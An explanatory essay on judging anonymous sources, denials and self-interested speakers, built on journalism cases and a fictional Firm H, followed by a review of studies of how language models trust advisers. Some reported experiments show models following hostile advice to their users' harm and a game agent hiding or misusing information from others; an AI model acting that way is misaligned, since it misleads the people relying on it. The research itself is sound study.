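News Literacy Matters analyses an example from September 2019, when the Washington Post reported on a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with a foreign leader. The Post credited "two former U.S. officials familiar with the matter", who wanted anonymity because they "were not authorized to discuss the matter publicly". The wording gives the number of sources and suggests how they might have had access, but former officials may have learned about a current matter from people still in government. The lack of authorisation explains why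 they needed anonymity, but not why they wanted to talk.

News Literacy Matters advises readers to trust stories handled this way, partly because a named politician, Adam Schiff, confirmed that the complaint existed. That advice is a little too trusting. Schiff's confirmation was good evidence that somebody had filed a complaint, but he was a political opponent of Trump, and the existence of a complaint doesn't show that its contents are accurate.

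RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, a guide for broadcasters, asks how the audience would judge the same information if it knew the source's name and motives. An assistant can't learn the name, but it can consider who the source is likely to be. If an article's description fits both an engineer, whose claim about Firm H would be convincing, and a competitor's banker, whose claim would count for almost nothing, the assistant should give the claim a weight somewhere in between.

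### Two sources with one origin

Many newspapers require a second source before they publish an anonymous claim. Nancy Barnes, then executive editor of the Houston Chronicle, told Sullivan that the paper wanted two sources with the same first-hand knowledge, except when it had a "golden source", such as a police chief discussing an investigation. A police chief has access to the facts but is also an involved party who may want the investigation to look good. The exception is therefore safer for a claim about the date of an arrest than for a claim that officers behaved properly.

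A rule requiring a second source helps only if that source didn't get the story from the first. Suppose one accusation puts the probability of a hidden leak at 43%, and a reporter then calls another former employee. If this person has independent knowledge, they would confirm the story 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so their confirmation would raise the probability to about 69%. But if there is a 50% chance that they only heard the story from the first source and would confirm it regardless, their confirmation raises the probability to only about 52%. The reporter can reduce this risk by asking each person how they know.

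The New York Times did not scrutinise its sources well enough before the invasion of Iraq. In May 2004 its editors published "The Times and Iraq", a review of their own coverage, in which they found that many of the flawed articles had relied on Iraqi exiles and defectors who wanted the United States to remove Saddam Hussein. US officials who also favoured intervention had often confirmed the exiles' accounts. According to the review, those officials later admitted that they had sometimes fallen for misinformation from the same exiles. When an official confirmed a defector's claim, both accounts might therefore have had the same origin, and both people might have wanted the claim to be true.

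One New York Times article described an Iraqi engineer who said he had worked on secret weapons facilities in underground wells, private villas and beneath a Baghdad hospital. The paper's later review noted that American officials had since taken him back to Iraq and failed to find evidence of weapons programmes at the sites. The United States never found the stockpiles its government had cited as a reason for war. CJR's *What do journalists owe their sources, their audiences* concludes that the Times and other organisations misled the public by relying too heavily on anonymous sources.

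Anonymity was only part of the problem. The reporters knew who the exiles were and had sometimes named them, so a rule that an editor must know each source's identity would not have corrected the reporting. The reporters needed to ask the officials where their information came from and to look for people who disagreed. In September 2002 the Times reported that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes to make nuclear weapons fuel. This claim came from American intelligence, not from defectors, but experts inside the government disagreed about the tubes. The Times later learned of their doubts but reported them deep in an article on an inside page. Even two sources with independent knowledge can give a false impression if a reporter speaks to only one side of an argument.

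News sites often repeat one another's stories, which makes it easier for an assistant to make the same mistake. The two news sites that repeated the forum post don't satisfy a two-source rule. The security manager is closer to a second source, but only for the deletion of the logs.

### Asking the accused

Reporters are supposed to contact people before publishing accusations against them. The Associated Press's *Telling the Story* requires "significant efforts" to reach anyone a story portrays negatively, and reasonable time for them to respond. If the reporter can't reach them, the story must explain what the reporter tried. Reuters tells its journalists not to present allegations as fact. Newspapers also have a legal reason for this caution, because they can be liable for repeating a false accusation.

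The accused can give a useful answer only if they know what the accusation is. In November 2014 Rolling Stone published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student identified only as Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity in September 2012. Before publication, the reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, told the president of the fraternity's local chapter that she had heard allegations of gang rape and asked for comment. She didn't tell him the date of the alleged party or the other details Jackie had given her.

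Rolling Stone later asked Columbia Journalism School to investigate. Steve Coll, Sheila Coronel and Derek Kravitz reported in April 2015 that asking the fraternity a fuller question could have exposed the problems before publication. The fraternity later said it had held no party on the date of the alleged attack and that none of its members matched Jackie's description of the man who had taken her there. Erdely also hadn't found this man or spoken to three friends who had met Jackie that night, and whose accounts later contradicted the article. Police found no evidence to support the article's account of the attack, though their chief said this didn't mean that nothing terrible had happened to Jackie. The magazine retracted the article.

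The magazine did ask the fraternity for comment, but its question gave the fraternity almost nothing to check. Vague questions like this weaken the earlier argument that a bare denial after a month should count against Firm H. If a reporter asked the firm only whether it had "had any security problems", the denial may lack details because the question did, not because the firm is guilty. Before an assistant draws any conclusion from a vague answer, it should check whether the article says what the reporter asked and how long the firm had to reply.

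The wording of an answer also matters. These examples could all appear in articles about Firm H.

| Wording in the article | What a reader can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Firm H denied hiding a leak" | The firm knows about the accusation and disputes it | Whether the spokesperson checked, and whether the denial is true |
| "Firm H declined to comment" | A reporter reached the firm, which chose not to answer | Whether the reason was guilt, legal advice or a general policy |
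| "Firm H did not respond before publication" | A reporter tried to reach the firm | Whether anybody there saw the question in time |
| "Firm H has no evidence that anyone misused customer data" | The firm disputes that it knows of any misuse | Whether the data leaked, and whether the firm looked for misuse |

The last example is a *narrowly worded denial*, which rejects one version of an accusation and leaves others open. Readers can easily mistake it for a denial of the whole story. An assistant can avoid this mistake by listing exactly what the accuser claimed and checking which parts the denial contradicts. Firm H's statement about misuse doesn't contradict the claim that it hid a leak.

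In October 1972, during the Watergate scandal, the Washington Post reported that Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of Nixon's campaign, had told a grand jury that the president's chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, controlled a secret fund. Sloan's lawyer flatly denied that Sloan had testified to this. Woodward and Bernstein recount in *All the President's Men* (1974) that the denial was correct, because nobody had asked Sloan about Haldeman before the grand jury. But Haldeman did control the fund. The reporters were wrong about the testimony, and the denial made their correct claim about the fund look false too.

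One of their confirmations had also gone wrong. Bernstein had asked a government lawyer to hang up before he counted to ten if there was a problem with the story, and otherwise to stay on the line. The lawyer misunderstood and stayed on the line, meaning to warn him.

Newsweek had a similar problem in 2005 with a story that US interrogators at Guantanamo Bay had desecrated a Quran. It retracted the story after its anonymous source said he couldn't be sure he had read about the incident in the government report that Newsweek cited. Before publishing, the magazine had shown the story to a Defense Department official, who objected to a different passage and said nothing about the Quran. The official may not have known whether that claim was true, so the lack of a denial was weak evidence for it.

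A narrow denial is somewhat suspicious when the speaker could easily have answered the whole accusation. But an innocent firm's lawyers may let it state only what it has already checked. For example, the firm may have finished looking for misuse but still be investigating how somebody got into its servers. A later, broader denial would remove much of the suspicion. The suspicion grows if the firm gives the same narrow answer months later, when a reporter has asked directly about the leak.

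An assistant can change a denial's meaning by choosing the wrong verb. Reuters warns against "refute", which means to disprove, and "failed to comment", which suggests wrongdoing. If an article reports that a firm "denied" a leak and an assistant writes that the firm "refuted" it, the user may think the firm has supplied proof.

### Wikipedia's rules for claims about oneself

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can't interview anyone, so their position is closer to an assistant's than a reporter's is. They have to decide what to do with statements that people and companies have already published. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may use self-published material as a source about its own author if it meets five conditions:

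- The claim is neither unduly self-serving nor exceptional.
- It doesn't concern other people or organisations.
- It doesn't concern events unrelated to the author.
- Nobody has reasonable doubts about whether the author really published it.
- The article doesn't rely mainly on such sources.

An editor could cite Firm H's website for the location of its head office, but not as evidence that the firm had never hidden a leak, because that claim is plainly self-serving. Nor could an editor cite the competitor's blog as evidence that Firm H had hidden one, because the competitor would be making a claim about somebody else. If the security manager posted the email online, an editor might use it for the manager's own admission but not for the remark about the chief executive. The US Supreme Court made a similar division in *Williamson*, although Wikipedia's editors arrived at theirs without a theory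 of confessions.

The policy works less well for routine facts that only look harmless. An editor might have accepted the employee count on the fictional website from Elliott's ProPublica investigation unless it had seemed exceptional. A company can gain customers or investors by exaggerating how many people it employs, so even an ordinary number can be self-serving.

Wikipedia's editors disagree more openly about denials. Two of their essays, which are opinion, not binding policy, are named after Mandy Rice-Davies, a figure in the Profumo affair, a British political scandal. When a lawyer told her in court in 1963 that Lord Astor denied having had an affair with her, she replied, "He would, wouldn't he?" One essay argues that a predictable denial is uninformative and usually doesn't deserve space. The other replies that an encyclopedia should include the denial when it reports a serious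 accusation.

The first essay is right that a predictable denial, such as Firm H's, is almost worthless as evidence. Astor would presumably have denied the affair whether or not it had happened, so Rice-Davies's remark doesn't show that he was lying, though some people quote it as if it did.

The second essay has the better argument about what to print, because a reader who sees only the accusation may think that the accused accepts it or was never asked about it. Wikipedia's binding policy on living people also says that articles should include a subject's denial of such allegations, but should not give it more weight than the sources justify. One sentence is usually enough for a bare denial. A denial that names an auditor, gives a date or disputes only part of the accusation needs more space, because readers can check those details or notice what the accused left unanswered.

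## Do language models discount a speaker who stands to gain?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models, like judges and editors, consider what a speaker stands to gain before relying on a statement. They call this ability *vigilance*, which means adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's motives and knowledge. A vigilant assistant would give little weight to the competitor's blog about Firm H but would still believe an honest insider. Models do well on short, artificial tests that state the speaker's interest openly, but they do much worse on more realistic tasks, where they trust some statements too much and others too little.

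### A yardstick for trust

To judge whether a model discounts a speaker correctly, researchers need to know how large the discount should be. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used a mathematical model of a rational listener that three of them had developed earlier. It begins with a speaker who recommends an action and cares partly about the listener's reward and partly about their own:

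joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The number λ is the speaker's benevolence. It runs from 0 for someone who cares only about themselves to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. The speaker expects the listener to follow the recommendation, and is more likely to recommend an action with a higher joint reward:

probability of recommending an action ∝ exp(β × joint reward)

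Here β measures how consistently the speaker chooses the more rewarding option. The listener uses this rule to work out how likely the speaker would be to recommend the action if it were good for the listener, and how likely if it were bad, then applies Bayes' rule to infer how likely the action is to be good. We assumed these two probabilities in the earlier calculations for Firm H, but this model derives them from what the speaker wants.

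Suppose a customer of Firm H asks an adviser whether to move to the competitor. Moving is equally likely to give the customer a reward of 1 or −1, and staying gives everybody 0. The competitor may pay the adviser a commission worth 2 if the customer moves. Let β be 3 and λ be 0.8 for a close friend and 0.2 for a stranger.

For a friend who earns the commission, the joint reward from a good move is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the friend recommends it with probability exp(3.6) / (exp(3.6) + 1), or 97%. The joint reward from a bad move is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so the friend recommends it 23% of the time. A recommendation is about 4.2 times as likely when the move is good as when it is bad, which raises the customer's belief that moving is good from 50% to 81%.

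| Adviser | Commission | Recommends a good move | Recommends a bad move | Customer's belief that moving is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | None | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| Friend | 2 | 97% | 23% | 81% |
| Stranger | None | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Stranger | 2 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 50% |

The commission makes the friend's advice somewhat weaker and the stranger's worthless. The stranger would recommend moving whether or not it was a good idea, much as nearly every accused firm issues a denial. A listener who doesn't know how much the adviser cares about them, or whether the adviser earns a commission, has to average over the possibilities.

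This model accounts only for motives. It assumes the adviser knows whether moving is good, so it would overrate advice from a competitor who knows nothing about Firm H's servers. Wu and colleagues accept that a complete test would also need to model how much the speaker knows.

### Advice and stolen answers

The first of their three experiments tested whether models distinguish what somebody chooses to tell them from what they find out by accident. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained, and Player 1 saw a clearer version. After making a first guess, Player 2 saw either a number that Player 1 had sent as advice or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 had supposedly spied on. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles.

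Both models moved further towards an answer they had spied on than towards one given as advice, as people had done in an earlier version of the experiment. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. This was an easy test, because the instructions told Player 2 that the advice didn't have to be honest and that spying always revealed the other player's real guess.

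When the models reasoned step by step, they gave more weight to the other player's number. In three of four conditions they moved over 60% of the way to it, while people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers. Wu and colleagues see this as a possible weakness, but it may be partly sensible. The models' first guesses were right less often than people's, and a player with a poor view of the picture has more reason to rely on one with a good view.

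### Sixteen speakers with different motives

The second experiment resembles the example of the customer and the commission. A speaker recommended an option, such as a credit card, and the language model rated how good the option was. The speaker was a romantic partner, close friend, neighbour or stranger, and would receive a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000, which makes 16 combinations. Other versions concerned property and medicine.

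In separate conversations, the language model also rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how attractive each bonus was. The researchers put these ratings into the rational model, then compared the language model's opinions of the recommended options with the rational model's predictions and with people's opinions. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

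| Language model | Type | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Large | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Large | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Large | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Small | 0.608 | 0.701 |
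| Llama 3.2-3B | Small | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Small | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The four large models did well. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse, especially when they advised a user instead of receiving the recommendation themselves. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model fell from 0.793 when it received the recommendation to −0.141 when it advised a user. This is worrying because a research assistant always reads statements on somebody else's behalf. But the researchers ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 for most of the others, and limited their output to 750 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut their reasoning short.

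Even the high correlations don't establish that a model discounts interested speakers enough. If a language model always lowered its rating by a tenth as much as the rational model did, such as by one point instead of ten for a large bonus, the correlation would still be perfect. Also, all 16 speakers appeared in one conversation, which made the differences between them obvious. A user who asks about Firm H's denial doesn't supply other speakers for comparison.

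### Real adverts

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from randomly chosen YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the quality of each product. In separate conversations, the models rated how much the channel gained from the deal and how much it cared about its viewers.

The same three models had reached correlations of 0.845 to 0.911 with the rational model in the previous experiment. On the adverts, their correlations ranged from −0.011 to 0.190 across 12 combinations of model and prompt, and averaged about 0.06. Reminding the models to consider the channel's motives raised most of the correlations, but none exceeded 0.312. The length of the transcripts seems to be part of the problem. Even with the reminder, the correlation was higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than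 for the longest quarter in 10 of the 12 combinations, and close to zero for both in the other two.

The experiment shows that the models' opinions of the products hardly depended on their opinions of the people selling them. It does not show that the models believed the adverts, because nobody measured how good the products were. A model that called every product mediocre would also have a correlation near zero, and its judgments might be reasonable. Part of the drop may also come from the choice of material. Every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied much less than they did between a partner with no bonus and a stranger with $1,000.

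Still, assistants usually read text that is more like these transcripts than like the short stories about credit cards. For example, the competitor that blogs about Firm H won't begin by stating how much it would earn if readers believed the blog.

All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times, but newer models aren't necessarily better at this. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the latest of which was GPT-5, and found that newer and larger models were no better at giving more weight to reliable sources.

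### Following advice that looks bad

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) studied six more recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. These models had to act on what they read. In a web task, they followed links to find a safe download of a pirated game while avoiding pages with viruses. In a shopping task, they looked for the best deal among several listings, one of which was a real scam. In a code task, they chose among four proposed changes to a program, only one of which fixed a security flaw.

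Another model, GPT-5, sent suggestions as the adviser. The researchers gave it the right answer and told it either to help or to mislead. They told the model doing the task only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and hostile advice lowered it by 40.6. Hostile advice lowered success most in the web tasks (50.0 points) and the shopping tasks (46.1), and less in the code tasks (25.8). Perhaps the models found code easier to judge for themselves than a stranger's listing. The figures are rough because there were only four web tasks and ten of each other type.

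The models seem to have followed helpful and hostile advisers about equally, as one would expect if they paid little attention to whether the adviser was honest. Helpful advice removed about two-thirds of their failures, while hostile advice turned a little over half of their successes into failures. Hostile advice seems twice as powerful because the models had more room to get worse than to improve.

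Being good at a task gave models little protection against hostile advice. The correlation between their scores without advice and with hostile advice was 0.28, which could be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in the web task but only 10 in the code task.

Robinson and colleagues then asked each model to rate the action the adviser wanted, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Helpful suggestions averaged 0.54 and hostile ones −0.47, and every model could tell the two apart. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise bad advice but don't use this ability because they trust the adviser too readily.

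Their explanation is plausible, though averages can't prove it. A model might have rated most hostile suggestions correctly and followed only the few it misjudged. Comparing each rating with the action the same model took in the same situation would help settle this.

The models' trust can also be defended, because the task instructions introduced the adviser, which could reasonably be taken as a sign that the adviser was worth hearing. The models were not told what the adviser might gain, whereas Wu's models were told the exact bonus. The experiment therefore measures trust in a speaker whose motives are unknown, such as the forum poster, more than it measures how far models discount a speaker with a known interest, such as the spokesperson. The finding is still worrying for research assistants, which often have to guess what a speaker wants.

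Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between what models can notice and what they use. In one scenario, an analyst disagreed with three other sources about a company's customer retention rate. The analyst had data on 2,400 accounts and gave a range of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossibly precise for that sample. When six models reviewed the claim on its own, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. When they had to combine all four sources into one estimate, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the range in only 12% to 29% of cases. Even when they questioned it, they still relied on the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time.

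An assistant that reads about Firm H is in the second situation. If a user asked only about the security manager's email, the assistant might notice that the remark about the chief executive shifts the blame. With five other pages to summarise, it could easily include the remark without taking this into account. Models may also react to an accusation more than to the person making it. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested models in the party game Werewolf, where some players secretly work against the rest. Accusations made the models more suspicious of the accused even when the accuser was one of the secret opponents.

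### Too little trust in honest speakers

A model could resist all hostile advice by believing nobody, so tests of vigilance also need honest speakers. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether models trust teachers appropriately, but their correlations for ten models in translation lessons match Wu's figures for credit cards, property and medicine to the third decimal place. Different tasks would almost never produce identical results, so these figures shouldn't count as separate evidence. The paper also treats a smaller response to a teacher's correction as an improvement, so it couldn't detect too little trust.

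*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a game in which four language models choose among four rooms. Three rooms have food and one is deadly. A player alone in a food room scores 2, two players who share one score 1 each, and larger groups score nothing. A player who enters the deadly room loses a point. One player knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone does. The researchers tested eight models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

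The informed player usually kept the secret or misused it, but in 79 runs it acted honestly, mostly by warning the others. About half of the players who received these honest signals expressed doubt, including 84% of those played by Claude Opus 5 and 76% of those played by Claude Fable 5. Of the players who expressed doubt, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those who didn't.

The players had some reason to doubt the warning. Somebody who wants a food room to themselves can gain by calling it deadly, so a warning in this game is a self-interested statement. The players also had no reason to think that the speaker could know whether the room was deadly. But informed players very rarely lied outright, and doing so was their main behaviour in only one of 392 runs. They mostly kept quiet or suggested that somebody else take the deadly room.

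Casey and colleagues can't be certain that doubt caused the bad choices, because the players had only 35 seconds for discussion and some may have lost time by arguing. The researchers did rule out the possibility that players objected because an earlier plan had sent them to the deadly room. Those players expressed doubt 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the other players.

In another version of the game, the researchers told every player that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. When the informed player was honest, at least one other player entered the deadly room in 88% of runs of the earlier version, but in only 1 of 229 runs of this one. The informed players also gave clearer warnings in this version, so greater trust doesn't explain the whole change. But the players still had their motives for lying, which suggests that the doubters had mainly wondered how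 the speaker could know. For the same reason, an assistant might doubt an honest engineer's accusation against Firm H if it can't see that the engineer has access to the servers.

Models differ in how much they trust a speaker at the start. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models decided over repeated rounds whether to trust reporters who were right 80% of the time. In the first round, two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Sonnet declined to trust 80% to 100% of the reporters, while Anthropic's Opus trusted them from the beginning. After 12 rounds, all of these models had settled close to the correct level of trust.

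With enough feedback, the initial attitude toward a speaker stops mattering. But a research assistant rarely gets it, because it meets most speakers once and never learns whether they told the truth. Two assistants that would agree after a dozen rounds of feedback could therefore give opposite answers about an engineer neither has encountered before.

Attempts to make models more careful can also make them distrust good evidence. Pradhan and Goley found that prompts to check the statistics lowered several models' trust in valid figures as well as in impossible ones. They call this blanket scepticism, but that label seems slightly too harsh for the best results, because Claude Opus 4.5 still distinguished between the two. With a detailed checklist, it reduced its reliance on the impossible figures by 0.39 and on the honest analyst's valid figures by 0.18, on a scale where 1 means adopting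 the analyst's estimate completely.

### Truth bias and lie bias

Researchers had earlier studied the simpler question of whether a model can tell from a person's statement alone that the person is lying. In psychology, *truth bias* is a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are, and *lie bias* is the opposite tendency. If half the statements in a test are lies, a judge with neither bias calls about half of all the statements true.

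In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and early chatbots, including GPT-4. People called 59% to 64% of the statements true and were right only 50% to 53% of the time. The chatbots called 67% to 99% of them true, and remained almost completely truth-biased even when given a prompt meant to make them suspicious.

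A year later, a different model showed the opposite bias in some tests. In *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), David Markowitz and Timothy Levine reported 12 studies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model classified 71.7% of people as truthful when they talked about their friends, but it classified more than three-quarters of students as liars when they denied cheating in an interrogation.

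In one of the studies, as reported in Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, the model was right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of true statements, which means it called 80.5% of the honest people liars. The likelihood ratio of a "liar" verdict is therefore 0.858 / 0.805, or about 1.07. Such a verdict would raise a 20% chance that somebody was lying to only 21%.

The setting probably reversed the bias by changing how likely the model was to label any speaker a liar. People seldom have a reason to lie about whether they like a friend, but an interrogation implies that somebody already suspects them. A starting probability based on the setting can be sensible if it matches how often people in that setting lie, but here it didn't. With a realistic proportion of liars among the interviewees, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A model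 trained to associate interrogations with guilt will misjudge most honest suspects, however thoroughly it analyses their answers.

In the newest replication, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, 700 statements from court trials, cheating interviews, hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The models made 39,200 judgments, each guided by one of seven theories of deception. They were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of the statements true, so on average they performed much as people do.

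The theory in the models' instructions hardly affected their accuracy, which stayed between 50.9% and 58.8%, but it greatly changed how often they called statements true. Under truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and usually believe each other, the models called 88.1% of statements true. Under the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others can check, they called only 32.2% true.

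The verifiability approach was among the more accurate of the seven theories, but it had a strong lie bias. As with Firm H's bare denial, missing details count against a speaker only if an honest one could have given them. Someone who says that a friend is kind, or that a hotel room was pleasant, may have few details that a stranger could check. Models that counted missing details against every speaker would mistake ordinary vagueness for deceit, which could explain the bias.

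A statement's wording may also reveal very little about whether the speaker believes it. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for claims that they did or didn't believe. The usual verbal signs of lying, such as shorter sentences and fewer uses of "I", had almost no relation to whether the writers believed what they wrote. Language models performed close to chance at telling the two kinds of text apart. With simple prompts, the models, including larger ones, called most of the texts truthful. When asked to reason step by step, some models instead called most of the texts deceptive.

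The spokesperson's short denial gives an assistant even less text to work with. If a user pastes it in and asks whether it sounds like a lie, the assistant's answer may depend more on whether the user mentions the accusation than on the wording of the denial.

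## Do language models take sides between accuser and accused?

An assistant could misjudge self-interested speakers at random, or it could consistently favour one party to a dispute. A consistent bias would be worse, because the errors would keep harming the same kind of party instead of cancelling out. Researchers have studied how models treat the accused, the accuser and the user, though mostly in separate experiments with different models.

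### When the accused speaks

Cho-Ying Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested how a defendant's statement affects language models' verdicts. The test, JuryBench, contains 500 invented criminal cases under US law, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and politics. They chose a verdict from a list of charges, with and without a statement from the defendant, and made 432,000 decisions in total.

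In one case, a man died of a single stab wound after a late-night argument in his partner's apartment. Her fingerprints are on the kitchen knife, and neighbours heard a fight. In her statement, she says he had threatened her for weeks and came at her with a bottle, and that she hadn't planned to kill him.

A legal expert gave each possible verdict a severity score from 0 to 15. Not guilty scores 0, minor crimes score up to 5, and serious crimes score more. Wu then calculated:

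effect of the statement = severity without it − severity with it

A positive number means that the statement helped the defendant. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Lighter verdict | Harsher verdict | No change | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | +0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.8% | −0.24 |
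| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.9% | 14.1% | 75.0% | −0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | −0.59 |

Across all 20 models, the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of decisions. Fifteen models were harsher on average after hearing the defendant. The average effects are small for a 15-point scale because most verdicts did not change.

The models' reasons suggest that a statement could backfire because some jurors found it inconsistent and others treated remorse as an admission of guilt. A statement could help if it supplied a legal defence. For example, a woman charged over a murder weapon explained that she had feared retaliation against her family, and a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict to not guilty.

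A harsher verdict after a statement can be fair. The woman in the stabbing case admits that she stabbed her partner, which a juror might otherwise have doubted. Her admission hurts her case and her claim about the bottle helps it, so a careful juror would weigh them separately, as the Supreme Court did with the confession in *Williamson*. A juror who believed the admission but doubted the excuse could reasonably reach a harsher verdict.

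JuryBench can't show how often this happened, because the statements mix denial, justification and remorse. It also can't show how models treat a denial like that of Firm H's spokesperson, which admits nothing and expresses no regret. The cases have no correct verdict to compare with, since Wu wanted cases that people could argue about. On average, the most common verdict in a case received only 64.5% of the decisions.

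Wu compares the unchanged verdicts to the behavior of human jurors, many of whom, according to research, make up their minds early and then stick to their opinion. This comparison is doubtful, because the models seem to have judged the two versions of a case separately and so had no earlier verdict to stick to. A verdict may have stayed the same because the physical evidence mattered more than the speech. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since a model can give different verdicts on the same case.

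In a small comparison, 12 Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the defendant's statement. They kept their verdict 70% of the time, made it lighter 13% of the time and made it harsher 17% of the time. The statement's average effect on their judgments was −0.29. On the same cases, 12 of the models had a more negative average than the human group and eight didn't. Harshness towards defendants who speak therefore doesn't seem unique to language models, though 12 people are too few to establish what human jurors do.

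Similarity between juror and defendant influenced the models more consistently than emotion or remorse did. Most models were more lenient after a statement when their juror's politics matched the defendant's background. But the instructions told the models that their role might affect their decision, so the result shows that they can act out a biased juror. It is weak evidence about an assistant that hasn't been asked to play one.

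### How models see an accuser's motives

Two studies from 2026 examined how models judge a person who reports wrongdoing. Both used a story in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a national newspaper.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate Bauer's possible motives from 1 to 6. They compared these ratings with those from two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people. The table shows how the ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, with the smaller human sample for comparison.

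| Motive | Change in people's ratings | Change in the five models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Intent to harm | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought a doctor who reported fraud was more dutiful, but also more likely to want to harm Schmitt. They didn't think reporting showed more concern for others, but every model's answers indicated that it did. One possible reason is that the survey asked whether Bauer wanted to "help others" without specifying whom, and a doctor who keeps quiet helps Schmitt.

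Across all versions of the story, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.91 points lower, and intent to harm 1.07 points lower. People who thought that Bauer wanted to do harm tended to think less of Bauer's character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They tested Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1. Compared with people, all five models rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile. In some comparisons, though, Claude's ratings differed from people's by less than a tenth of a point.

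Rating scales bring up malice explicitly, so Wu and Shi also asked Gemma to explain in its own words how an employee behaved in a story. In the story, an insurance company employee learns that colleagues have misled customers. Depending on whether and to whom the employee reported it, 8.5% to 16.3% of people wrote that he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Gemma gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers.

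When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned malice in 55% to 93% of its answers. A sentence about him moving an armchair in his apartment had little effect, leaving the rate at 0% to 7%. So Gemma can attribute malice to an accuser, but rarely does unless the text provides a reason.

### Does the model hide its suspicions?

Training may teach a model to avoid accusing people of bad motives. If so, Gemma could detect malice in a text but leave it out of the answer. Wu and Shi checked for this with a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal numbers how strongly an idea is present.

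The researchers first prepared 70 everyday stories, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the character's motive. They compared the numbers inside Gemma as it processed these versions and found a pattern that goes with each motive. They then gave Gemma a survey question about Bauer and measured the patterns just before it produced its rating.

To compare the probe's reading with the rating, they put both on one scale, where 1 is the level for stories that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for stories that state an opposite motive. These were the values when Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic.

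| Motive | Probe's reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
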